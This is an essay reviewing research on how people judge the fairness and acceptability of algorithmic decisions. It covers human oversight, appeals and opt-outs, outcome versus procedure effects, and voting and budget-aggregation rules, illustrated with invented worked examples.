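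Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, which studied how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then asked 223 people online to judge a fully automated system or one that combined a human with an algorithm. Participants thought the combination was more able and more benevolent, and exploratory analysis suggested they also thought it had more integrity. Whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public, had no clear effect on these judgments. Perceptions of ability and integrity accounted for the link between human involvement and perceived fairness. If so, people judge the process to be fairer partly because they expect the human to be competent and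 honest, so a human who turned out to be neither would not help.

An earlier experiment found that having a human check only some of an algorithm's decisions did not make the procedure seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose loan application an algorithm had refused. In some versions, a bank employee oversaw the decision if the algorithm had low confidence in it. Fairness ratings were nearly the same with and without this oversight, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, oversight slightly lowered people's ratings of the process as consistent and unbiased.

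Part of the reason is probably that this employee had much less to do than the human in the hiring experiment, who made the final decision. Participants in the loan experiment also read about someone else and saw only one version of the process, whereas the job seekers compared two systems that might judge them. In Nagtegaal's research on decisions about public employees, which Yurrita and colleagues describe in their work on holiday rentals, people favoured a human-machine combination for complex tasks only when they saw it next to the human alternative. The 0.287 from the hiring experiment may therefore overstate how much a human would matter to an applicant who encounters only one employer's system.

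### Whether the human really decides

An official who approves whatever the algorithm suggests has formal authority but no real influence on the decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Green on reviewers who defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. Reviewers who do intervene can make automated decisions less accurate, as Sele and Chugunova found.

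Some arrangements give staff little chance to disagree. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a bank where front-desk employees can see a customer's credit score but, when the data are clear, have no authority over the decision. Uncertain cases go to risk analysts. A customer may believe that the employee across the desk is making the decision. Exceptions do happen, though. One adviser had assumed the bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

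Evidence from lending also shows that reviewers do not always defer to the algorithm. *Second Opinions* used data from LendingClub, an American lending company that randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets a human review the algorithm's decision. The random selection let the researchers compare borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles who did and did not get a human review. The reviewed borrowers ended up with significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also predicted who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers seem to have noticed risks that the algorithm missed.

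That answers the objection that a human reviewer adds nothing, but it also counts against the view that human review protects applicants. The review helped the lender price its loans, and the average borrower paid more. People who ask for a human may imagine someone who will make allowances for them, as the bank's caseworker did for the parents on leave.

Whether human intervention improves decisions depends on when people intervene. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports research in which loan evaluators were more likely to disagree with a model when its reasoning seemed inconsistent with itself or with the case. Those disagreements were much more likely to improve the final decision, and evaluators who were selective in this way did better with the model than either did alone. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. A city that told its officials to overrule the nursery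 algorithm more often could therefore get worse decisions.

The rate at which officials overrule an algorithm is a poor measure of whether they are doing their job. If they change two suggestions out of 100, they may be deferring to the algorithm, or the other 98 may have been right. The city could find out more by adding a few deliberately faulty suggestions and counting how many the officials catch. Applicants can't run such a test. Respondents in the hiring experiment read only that a human decides, and nothing suggests they would have been less impressed by a human who never disagreed with the AI.

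### What an appeal adds

In a scenario where Kim was refused a loan, the right to appeal increased perceived fairness more than oversight did. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could object and send new information for the same system to reassess, or that Kim could ask a different human to make a new decision from the original information. Both kinds of appeal clearly made the procedure seem fairer. The appeal factor accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain.

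Overall, participants rated the two appeals much the same, though they thought the human review more ethical. This is surprising, because a review by the system that made the original decision is less independent. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that the reviewer's identity is not the main concern. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people whose loan applications had failed gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who carried it out. This is consistent with the preference for human reviewers that Lyons and colleagues reported a year later, since people may want a human but want a fast answer more.

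Even with an appeal, people felt that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's chance to express views rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a human review. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also rose, but remained below −1.2. The largest improvement was in people's sense that the bank could correct the decision, which is Leventhal's correctability criterion and close to the definition of an appeal. In their written answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including the chance to talk to a bank employee, while 47 welcomed the speed of a process without humans.

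Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made an algorithmic decision seem fairer, so one experiment is not enough to show that appeals always help.

Timing also affects how people value human review. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine a loan application and choose between a human check before the bank announced its decision and a human appeal afterwards. When an algorithm made the initial decision, people preferred the earlier check. In a second experiment, with 974 people, some also read that a human revision could make a favourable decision unfavourable. This warning moved preferences towards the appeal.

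The warning matters because applicants who think of the human only as someone who will help may not realise that an appeal is safer for them than a human check of every case. Suppose an algorithm approves 60 of 100 loan applications, and a human reverses 10 percent of the decisions they check. If the human checks every case before the bank replies, six applicants the algorithm approved are refused and four it refused are approved. If the human checks only appeals and every refused applicant appeals, four people gain a loan and no one loses one.

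Nursery places complicate the comparison because there are only 30, so the city can grant a successful appeal only by taking a place from another family or keeping some in reserve. If it reserves three, the families ranked 28th to 30th lose places they would otherwise have had, unless enough appeals fail. Respondents in the hiring experiment saw appeals as an addition that involved no delay or effort and took nothing from other applicants. People might value appeals less if they knew who would lose out.

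### Making an appeal usable

According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an appeal is credible only if people know that they can appeal and how, an impartial reviewer reconsiders the case within a stated time, and the explanation and remedy make sense under the authority's published rules. For private companies, the paper proposes a separate internal appeals unit, with further appeal to an outside body such as an ombudsman or regulator.

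People also need grounds for an appeal. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) argues that this requires justifying the designers' choices, such as why they picked certain data, as well as explaining the person's own result. If a city's allocation system ignores irregular shifts, for example, a mother who knows why can argue that the reason does not apply to her. But she would then be challenging the policy rather than her records, and an official who can only correct records would have to reject her appeal.

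People seem to consider a process fairer when it includes a right to appeal, even if they lack such information. In Kim's case, the appeal raised perceived procedural fairness by about the same amount whether or not the bank had explained its refusal. An authority could therefore gain much of this approval by announcing an appeal that few people would know how to win.

People who want to contest a decision often need help from others. In Yurrita, Verma and colleagues' *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people asked for help understanding the decision, support in contesting it and a clear allocation of responsibility, among other interventions. In public services, advocates provide some of this help. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends giving advocates more resources and having systems offer to put applicants in touch with one. It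 also suggests that an algorithm could request more information in borderline cases, which might avoid a refusal.

Without such help, appeals may favour people who are already better off. Suppose 10 of the city's 70 refusals are mistakes, five affecting parents who are used to dealing with officials and five affecting parents who are not. If four of the first five appeal but one of the others does, and every justified appeal succeeds, the city will correct half its mistakes but widen the gap between the two groups. Both groups may have rated the right to appeal equally highly before they needed it.

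### Opting out

In the hiring experiment, the opt-out had nearly as large an effect as the appeal (0.129 against 0.156). Wang and colleagues compare the two to "exit" and "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it. A person who opts out doesn't have to show that the algorithm made a mistake. But the job seekers did not learn how accurate the human alternative was, how long it would take or whether an employer might hold it against them.

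An opt-out also creates a consistency problem when a city has a fixed number of places to allocate. If the algorithm scores 80 families and officials assess the other 20, the city has to combine two sets of judgments into one ranking. If the officials were slightly more generous than the algorithm, the 20 families would have an advantage, and families who heard about it would have a reason to opt out next year. The city could have the officials apply the same formula, but then families who opted out would get much the same result from a different assessor.

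The law does not always guarantee the option that people value. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to provide one. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but this requirement gives applicants no right they can invoke. EU data protection law comes closer, with a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions and rights to human intervention and to contest the result. A New York applicant might therefore get the audit, which added least to a system's appeal in the hiring experiment, but ask for a human and learn that the employer does not offer one.

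## How much procedure matters to people who lose

An authority needs voice, reasons and appeals most when it has to disappoint people. In the nursery case, the 30 families with places will seldom question the scoring, but many of the other 70 will. How far a better procedure can make up for a refusal depends on how strongly the procedure affects acceptance compared with outcome favourability, which is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted.

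Outcome favourability covers more than self-interest. Esaiasson and colleagues give the example of people who oppose a congestion tax because they think it would hurt poor people who have to drive. These opponents lose if the city introduces the tax, even if they never drive themselves.

### Four paths to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues put procedure and outcome into one causal model. The procedure affects how fair people think the decision-making was (path A), and perceived fairness affects whether they accept the decision (path B). The outcome also affects perceived fairness (path C), because people who lose tend to think worse of the procedure. Finally, the outcome affects acceptance directly (path D).

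Suppose the council lets residents vote on the nursery formula instead of leaving it to officials. Every variable runs from 0 to 1, and the effects are invented. Raising perceived fairness from 0 to 1 would raise acceptance by 0.4. The vote raises perceived fairness by 0.3, so it raises acceptance by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Getting the formula they wanted also raises residents' perceived fairness by 0.3, which adds 0.12 to acceptance, and it directly adds another 0.5. The outcome therefore raises acceptance by 0.62, about five times as much as the procedure does.

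In this example, some residents thought the vote was fair because their side had won. A researcher who only surveyed residents would find that those who thought the vote was fair were much more willing to accept the formula, and might conclude that the procedure had persuaded them. Most studies can't rule out that the outcome influenced people's views of fairness, because they don't vary the procedure and so can measure only path B.

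### The Swedish experiments

Esaiasson and colleagues estimated the four paths in 27 experimental comparisons, then ran a 28th experiment as a check. Eighteen of the 27 used written scenarios, and the other nine used the school classes that decided whether to donate real money or spend it on a party. Fifteen of the 27 compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. The other 12 compared two versions of the same procedure, such as open and secret voting.

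The table sets the invented values beside simple averages of the published estimates.

| Effect | Invented example | Average of the 27 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A: procedure on perceived fairness | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B: perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| C: outcome on perceived fairness | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| D: outcome on acceptance, directly | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Total effect of procedure on acceptance | 0.12 | 0.04 |
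| Total effect of outcome on acceptance | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On a seven-point scale, changing the procedure raised acceptance by about a quarter of a point, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by two points. The total effect of the outcome was statistically significant in all 27 comparisons, while the total effect of the procedure was significant in seven. The researchers describe the outcome effect as "about twice as strong", which understates the gap. In their estimates, the average outcome effect is nearly eight times the average procedure effect, and the ratio is close to two in only three comparisons.

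Winning also raised perceived fairness more than the procedure itself did (0.23 against 0.12). The gap was small in the 15 comparisons that involved a direct vote (0.24 against 0.20), so people notice when they get to decide for themselves. They seem to notice finer differences much less. Secret voting, a calmer debate and the choice between electing representatives and drawing them by lot had no significant effect on perceived fairness.

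Procedure mattered more when experimenters made some school classes vote again to favour the side that had lost the first vote. Letting the first vote stand raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half the effect of the outcome in the same comparison (0.249). Only a handful of classes took part, but the result suggests a limit on the general finding. Most of the experiments compared winning with losing, the widest possible difference in outcome, while the procedures they compared were all respectable and differed only modestly. They show that a government that already decides decently has little to gain from deciding slightly better, but not that people would accept a rigged vote.

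The outcome may also matter less in real life than in a questionnaire. When pupils only imagined choosing between a donation and a party, the outcome changed acceptance by a little over 0.5. In classes that really made the choice, the average effect was 0.21. Perhaps people overestimate how much losing will bother them, or perhaps the classes' discussion of the options for about 20 minutes beforehand made losing easier to accept. However, procedure had an average effect of only 0.02 in the real classes, so they provide no evidence that it matters.

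The 27 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from 12 rounds of data collection. The 28th experiment provides a useful check. In it, 1,001 Swedes from a panel of randomly recruited adults answered questions about a local ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.416. Deciding by referendum instead of in the local council raised it by 0.024, which was not statistically significant. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen reports a similar pattern from two other population surveys, in which influence over a decision generally did not make it more acceptable but a favourable outcome did.

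### When an algorithm decides

Two experiments suggest that people react to algorithms in much the same way. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 people in Germany to try out an AI system that allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same. They then received an official notice that gave them their preferred option in two of the four cases, chosen at random, and an alternative in the other two.

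Before the notice, some participants saw no explanation, some saw a short list of the factors the AI considered, and some saw a long explanation with a diagram of a neural network and a table of the whole group's preferences.

| Rating | Scale | Effect of getting the preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result | 1–5 | 1.44 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 1–5 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance | 1–5 | 0.69 |
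| Trust in the AI | 1–5 | 0.65 |
| Intention to use it | 1–7 | 0.86 |

The explanations had no overall effect on any of these ratings, but participants' views of the task had a small one. Participants placed each task on a 100-point scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical, and a shift of about 28 points towards mechanical raised the ratings by roughly 0.1. Seeing a task as more mechanical raised acceptance more among people who had got what they wanted than among those who had not, but it raised ratings of the result's fairness more among the losers, especially after the long technical explanation.

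The experiment may understate the value of explanations. Everyone had just answered questions about their preferences and circumstances, so even people who saw no explanation could guess what the AI took into account. The stakes were also low, since losers got a different garden rather than none, and participants knew that none of it was real.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment in which losing was more believable. It analyses responses from 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where a "Masters" qualification gives access to better-paid work. The researchers told each worker that an algorithm would use their work history to judge whether they deserved the qualification, then passed or failed them at random.

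Workers who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Some workers had read that the algorithm had a much higher error rate for some groups than for others, such as 10.7 percent for women and 2.6 percent for men. Reading this lowered ratings by only 0.40 points. By these estimates, among workers who expected to pass, one who passed would rate a biased algorithm about 4.5, and one who failed would rate an unbiased algorithm about 3.9.

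The researchers also varied whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, who had built it, whether it used machine learning or rules written by experts, and whether staff considered each decision. Together these features explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Publishing details lowered ratings when the algorithm was biased, perhaps because it led workers to expect something better.

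With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the effect of the outcome on perceived fairness (path C) averages 0.23 in the Swedish comparisons. It is about 0.21 in the kindergarten and gardens experiment and 0.17 in the Mechanical Turk experiment. The figures are close, although neither algorithm experiment included a human decision-maker for direct comparison. Wang, Harper and Zhu did not measure acceptance, so their study does not test the other half of the model.

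These results seem to conflict with the hiring experiment, in which job seekers valued having a human in charge as much as a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. But those job seekers were choosing between systems that had not yet judged them. Procedure may matter a lot when people choose a system and much less once they know what it has decided about them. If so, wide support for a city's nursery procedure before places are allocated may do little to console the families who are then refused.

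### Taking part in order to win

People may also value a procedure because they expect it to produce the outcome they want. Political scientists call the support a government earns by letting people take part "input legitimacy", and the support it earns through results "output legitimacy". Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, tried to separate the two in a laboratory.

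Students earned money through a tedious task and were told they should pay part of it as a tax to one or more of ten organisations. Nobody checked whether they paid. By default, the organisation was chosen at random. Students could give up some of their earnings to join a group whose members' preferences determined where the money went, under rules that gave either everything to the favourite or shares to several organisations. They also stated how much tax they would pay under each arrangement.

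Participants were willing to pay a substantial amount to avoid the random choice, and they paid more tax when they had a say. But the willingness to pay for a say came almost entirely from people who approved of the organisations they expected to be most popular, so it is weaker evidence for input legitimacy than it first appears. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go.

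That summary omits the original finding that having a say also raised tax payments somewhat among people whose favourites were unlikely to win, so participation had some value of its own. But each participant stated a payment for every arrangement, and people who compare arrangements side by side may feel they ought to pay more under a more democratic one.

The larger finding is discouraging for people who lose. If people want a vote mostly because they expect to win it, those who know they are in the minority have much less reason to value it.

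### Trust over many decisions

Esaiasson and colleagues accept that procedure may do more for trust in an authority than for acceptance of any one decision. Folger and Konovsky's factory survey suggested the same about trust in supervisors.

Procedure could affect people's trust in an authority more than outcomes do, because wins and losses can balance out over many decisions. Suppose two councils each make ten decisions, and a resident gets her way in five of them under either council. The outcomes give her no reason to trust one council more than the other. But if only one council listens to residents, she experiences that difference in all ten decisions. The argument fails for someone who loses nine times out of ten, because her few wins don't offset her losses.

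Such a resident may also blame the procedure for her losses. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Esaiasson says that losers easily come to feel the process was flawed. The release adds that people who keep feeling this way can lose faith in the democratic system. An authority with good procedures could therefore lose the trust of a permanent minority through path C.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports a trial of participatory budgeting, in which residents help to decide how a government spends public money. The process durably improved participants' view of the government's legitimacy, but on average they paid no more tax. Supporters of the governing party became much more willing to pay, while other participants became less willing. Taking part seems to have reminded these political losers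 that a party they did not support was in power.

In the experiment by Esch and colleagues, trust in the AI also depended on the outcome, and explanations had no effect on it. But participants rated their trust immediately after each decision, when the outcome was freshest in their minds. A test of this argument would need to follow participants through a year of decisions by the same system, which this experiment did not do.

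### Decisions about one person

The Swedish experiments concern policy decisions. Procedure may matter more when an authority decides about one person, who can use an appeal or a specific reason for the decision to get a mistake corrected. The social psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind suggest that procedure matters less when citizens react collectively to a policy than when they deal with the police or a planning office.

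Esaiasson and colleagues point out, however, that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found outcome effects that "dwarf" those of the procedure. The psychologists who ran them treated these effects as little more than a routine check that participants had noticed the outcome. The two algorithm experiments also involved individual decisions, and procedure made little difference in either.

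The German experiment on official letters is the best evidence for the other side. Every applicant had lost, and giving a specific reason raised the perceived fairness of an automated refusal by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as winning did in the other studies. However, participants were judging letters to strangers, and they rated fairness rather than acceptance. Even so, a city that gives no reasons probably has more to gain from changing its procedure than a Swedish council that already explains its decisions.

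### Whether losers care more about procedure

The average effect of procedure can hide a larger effect on losers. In a 1996 review, the psychologists Brockner and Wiesenfeld argued that procedure and outcome interact, so that procedure matters most when the outcome is bad. Losers look for an explanation, while winners have little reason to ask how an authority reached its decision. The invented figures below show acceptance with and without this interaction.

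| | Poor procedure | Good procedure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, winners | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| No interaction, losers | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Interaction, winners | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Interaction, losers | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

If half the people win, the average gain is 0.05 in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the average can't tell them apart.

Esaiasson and colleagues tested whether procedure affected winners and losers differently and found no evidence that it did, but they mention this only in a footnote. Most of their comparisons had between 57 and 312 participants each, too few to settle the question. An estimate of the difference in effect between winners and losers is about twice as uncertain as an estimate of the average effect. Even in the comparison on religious symbols, one of their largest, they could easily have missed a difference of 0.10.

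Esch and colleagues explicitly predicted that a short, clear explanation would help people who had lost and matter little to those who had won. They had more than 3,700 ratings, and for acceptance the data were more than 70 times as likely if there was no such interaction between explanation and outcome as if there was one. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used their software's very broad default assumptions about how large an effect could be, which favour a finding of no effect. A more basic problem is that the explanations had no overall effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about procedures that people do care about.

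The Mechanical Turk experiment also provides no evidence that procedure matters more to people who lose. Publishing details of the algorithm did not help workers significantly more if they failed than if they passed. Having staff consider each decision seems to have helped workers who failed 0.42 points less than those who passed, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Similarly, when players in Kleine and colleagues' experiment could reward the person who had divided their earnings, the benefit of voice was least certain among those who had received the smallest shares.

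Some researchers expect the opposite of what Brockner and Wiesenfeld predicted. Skitka and her colleagues argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an issue care little how an authority decides it, though Napier and Tyler dispute this. In surveys in Switzerland and the United States, Earle and Siegrist found that procedure did not affect people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Both views could be right if losers pay attention to procedure when they are disappointed but not when they think the decision is morally wrong.

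The dispute has limited importance for policy decisions. If the average effect of 0.04 in the Swedish comparisons came entirely from losers, and half the participants had lost, procedure would raise losers' acceptance by about 0.09, far less than the 0.33 they would gain from winning. Whether procedure affects losers more than winners could matter more for individual decisions, where some procedures have larger effects. An experiment could test this by giving real applicants real refusals and acceptances, with and without a specific reason or an appeal.

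### After the decision

Most of this research concerns what an authority does before it decides, but de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, test what it can do afterwards. They argue that people reconsider their view of a decision once it is official, which gives the authority another chance to persuade them. They identify four things that could help: how the authority announces the decision, how it explains it, whether it gives people a say afterwards, and whether it softens the harm.

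The researchers asked Swedish adults to imagine that their municipality was closing a school. In one experiment, 2,911 people read about the closure as members of the public, and half of them were to imagine that a friend's child went to the school. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went there. Everyone gave a first reaction, then read how the municipality had handled the decision before and after making it.

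According to the researchers' Swedish summary, *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), the imagined parents were harder to win over than the public. But they reacted better when the municipality told them directly instead of through the media, when it explained what the closure would achieve, such as better teaching, and when it let parents help decide how to carry it out. These steps helped whether or not the municipality had consulted parents beforehand, and consultation helped too.

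These findings are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. A say over the new school bus, or a promise to keep a meeting place open in the village, reduces the harm the closure does, so some of the benefit may come from a better outcome rather than a fairer procedure. Families refused a nursery place might likewise care more about a place with a childminder than about a better refusal letter.

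## Which voting and aggregation rules people accept

A city or company that lets people vote still has to decide how to count the votes, which can determine who loses. Suppose nine people score three chatbot policies from 0 to 10. Under policy A, the chatbot never gives opinions on contested political questions. Under B, it gives them only when asked, and under C, it gives them freely.

| | A: never | B: when asked | C: freely |
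|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Two people | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Three common aggregation rules produce three different winners from these scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: one vote each for a favourite | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a third | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Range voting: add up the scores | 40 | 38 | 48 | C |

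People could object to each result. More people put A first than any other policy, but five of the nine gave it 0. B would beat A by five to four and C by six to three in head-to-head votes, but it has the lowest total score. C has the highest total, but four people gave it 0. Range voting also rewards exaggeration. If the four people who wanted A had given B 6 points instead of 3, B would have won with 50 points instead of C, the policy they liked least.

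The nine people can't settle the matter by voting on the rule either. If they know the results, each will favour the rule that gives the policy they want. Plurality, the Borda count and range voting would then each win a vote on the rules held under that same method. They would probably agree more easily before anyone knows whom a rule will help.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that collective choices of this kind arise throughout an AI system's development, from selecting training data to setting the goals the system is trained to meet. They add that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, and that people should set those weights democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. The council would still need a rule for making its own decisions.

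People judge rules by more than whether their side wins. *Voters dislike disproportionality in electoral systems* (Plescia, Blais and Högström, 2020) reports a survey experiment in Austria, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Supporters of both large and small parties disliked systems in which seats did not match votes, even when the mismatch helped their own party.

### Ballots that record more

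A plurality ballot would not have shown that five of the nine people gave A no points at all. Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024), in *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, tested whether people prefer ballots that record more. They asked 120 people, with an average age of 25, to vote in four ways:

- Majority voting: choose one option.
- Combined approval voting: approve, disapprove or stay neutral on each option.
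- Range voting: give each option 0 to 4 points.
- Modified Borda count: rank as many options as you like. The lowest-ranked option gets 1 point, the next 2, and so on, and unranked options get none.

Participants used all four methods on a trivial question about colours and then on four questions about COVID-19 policy, each with five options. Every method chose the option with the most points, so the experiment tested ballots more than ways of counting them. The winner varied with the ballot on three of the four COVID-19 questions, and the question about intensive care had three different winners.

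After voting on each topic, participants rated every method from 0 to 4 on a single statement: that they would "comply with the result and accept it as fair" and that the result would reflect their own and other people's opinions. Because this legitimacy scale combines decision acceptance, perceived fairness and a sense of being represented, participants could not report that they would comply with a result they thought unfair.

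| Median rating (0–4) | Majority | Combined approval | Range | Modified Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| People who voted consistently | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| People who voted inconsistently | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Richer ballots had their clearest advantage on the COVID questions. One likely reason is that a single choice treats an option someone could live with in the same way as one they strongly oppose, which matters more for lockdowns than for colours. (The significance tests fit the medians poorly, since they showed no clear difference between majority and combined approval voting on COVID, despite medians of 1 and 3.)

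The advantage also depended on the voter. Hausladen and colleagues counted people as consistent if they gave their top rating to the same option on all four ballots. These people, who seem to have known what they wanted, rated range voting and the modified Borda count higher than inconsistent voters did. Inconsistent voters did not rate the modified Borda count as significantly more legitimate than majority voting. Ranking five options may feel like a burden to someone who has no settled order of preference. People who had given nearly every option a high score, and therefore had little use for the extra detail of range voting, also rated it lower.

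The order of the tasks may have exaggerated these differences. Everyone used the ballots in the same sequence, from the simplest to the most demanding, and rated them only after trying all four. Majority voting may have seemed crude because people had just used more precise ballots. Hausladen and colleagues also did not test how winning or losing affected the ratings, although the outcome mattered far more than the procedure in the Swedish experiments.

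### Letting people build the algorithm

People can also contribute their own priorities to an algorithm that then makes many decisions. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to places such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would have been fairer in terms of need, but might have meant longer drives for volunteers.

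The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered at least 40 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. A program used the answers to infer a model of how much weight each person gave to travel time, local poverty, the time since the recipient's last donation and several other factors. Fifteen people completed every stage, which included writing their own scoring rule and choosing between it and the inferred model. Ten chose the inferred model and five chose their own rule.

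When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With 100 eligible recipients, a recipient earns 99 points for each first place, 98 for each second place, and so on. A human dispatcher sees the 12 recipients with the highest totals and makes the final choice.

All but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they proposed 46 percent for the organisation's staff, 24 percent for recipients, 19 percent for volunteers and 11 percent for donors, and the researchers weighted the votes by these shares. Each employee's ranking counted more than eight times as much as each donor's. Even donors gave their own group little weight, since they have no further part in the process once the food leaves the building. People may accept very unequal votes if they can see a reason for them and have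 helped to set the weights.

Participants said the organisation and the algorithm seemed fairer and more trustworthy because the organisation was open to different groups. Eight came to view the organisation more sympathetically, four of them partly because making the choices themselves had shown them how hard the job was. Four participants said they felt more motivated to stay involved.

One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the organisation less after seeing other people's priorities. She cared most about poverty, income and access to fresh food, and learned that the staff gave these factors less weight than she did. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it, but she wondered whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had. A city that published how officials and parents would each weight the factors in the nursery formula might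 provoke similar reactions.

It is hard to tell how much the Borda count contributed to this. Five participants liked that it gave every recipient a score, and four called it democratic or compared it with elections. But three struggled to think of an alternative, and the researchers did not offer them one. The study also had no comparison group of people who only learned about the finished algorithm. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and a company that polls 10,000 people can't build that kind of relationship with each of them.

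The favourable opinions had some basis in fact. The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The median recipient would have received four donations instead of two, and more of the food would have gone to poor areas. The median drive would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a more basic objection to this approach. Using the assignment of students to schools as its example, it argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. In the nursery case, parents could each build a model of how to rank 100 families for 30 places, but they could not use it to say that the city should pay for 50. Staff from the recipient organisations represented the people who ate the donated food, who did not build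 models themselves.

### Dividing a budget

In participatory budgeting, several projects can win, so an aggregation rule can spread the benefits among groups that disagree. Most cities use what computer scientists call the greedy rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. An alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter an equal imaginary share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can cover the cost from what remains of their shares.

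In an invented town with €100,000 and 100 voters, each voter's share is €1,000.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | €60,000 | All 60 voters in the centre | Funded | Funded |
| Town square | €40,000 | 55 of the same 60 voters | Funded | Not funded |
| Playground | €40,000 | All 40 voters on the outskirts | Not funded | Funded |

Under Equal Shares, the 60 voters in the centre spend their whole €60,000 on the library and have nothing left for the square. The other 40 can then pay for the playground, so everyone gets something they voted for. The greedy rule leaves 40 people with nothing, but it satisfies more votes in total (115 against 100). *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied both rules to 35 real budget votes and found a similar trade-off, with Equal Shares making the results more equal but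 lowering average satisfaction.

Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked 180 students in Zurich to compare the Equal Shares and greedy rules. The students saw which of 24 projects each rule would fund, based on simulated votes, with the rules labelled only A and B. On average, they rated the fairness of the Equal Shares result at 3.61 out of 5 and the greedy result at 2.99. Each student then received one of three explanations, after which the average ratings were 3.93 for Equal Shares and 2.97 for greedy.

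One group read an explanation of how the two rules work. Afterward, 49 percent said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87 percent for the greedy rule. Yet the explanation raised Equal Shares' fairness rating by about half a point and hardly changed the greedy rule's. Another group saw how each result divided the money between districts and types of project, which made Equal Shares seem fairer and the greedy rule less fair.

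People can therefore think a rule is fair without fully understanding it. The students formed their preference before they knew how either rule worked, so it began as a judgment about who got what, which is a matter of distributive justice. Their preference doesn't show that they would have found the procedure fair if it had produced a result they disliked.

Weak evidence suggests that Equal Shares might seem fairer than the greedy method to people whose preferred projects lose. Students whose chosen projects did well thought the greedy result was fairer than other students did, while Yang and colleagues found no significant link of this kind for Equal Shares. But a study of 180 people could miss a modest link, and the results came from simulated votes, so no one had actually lost anything.

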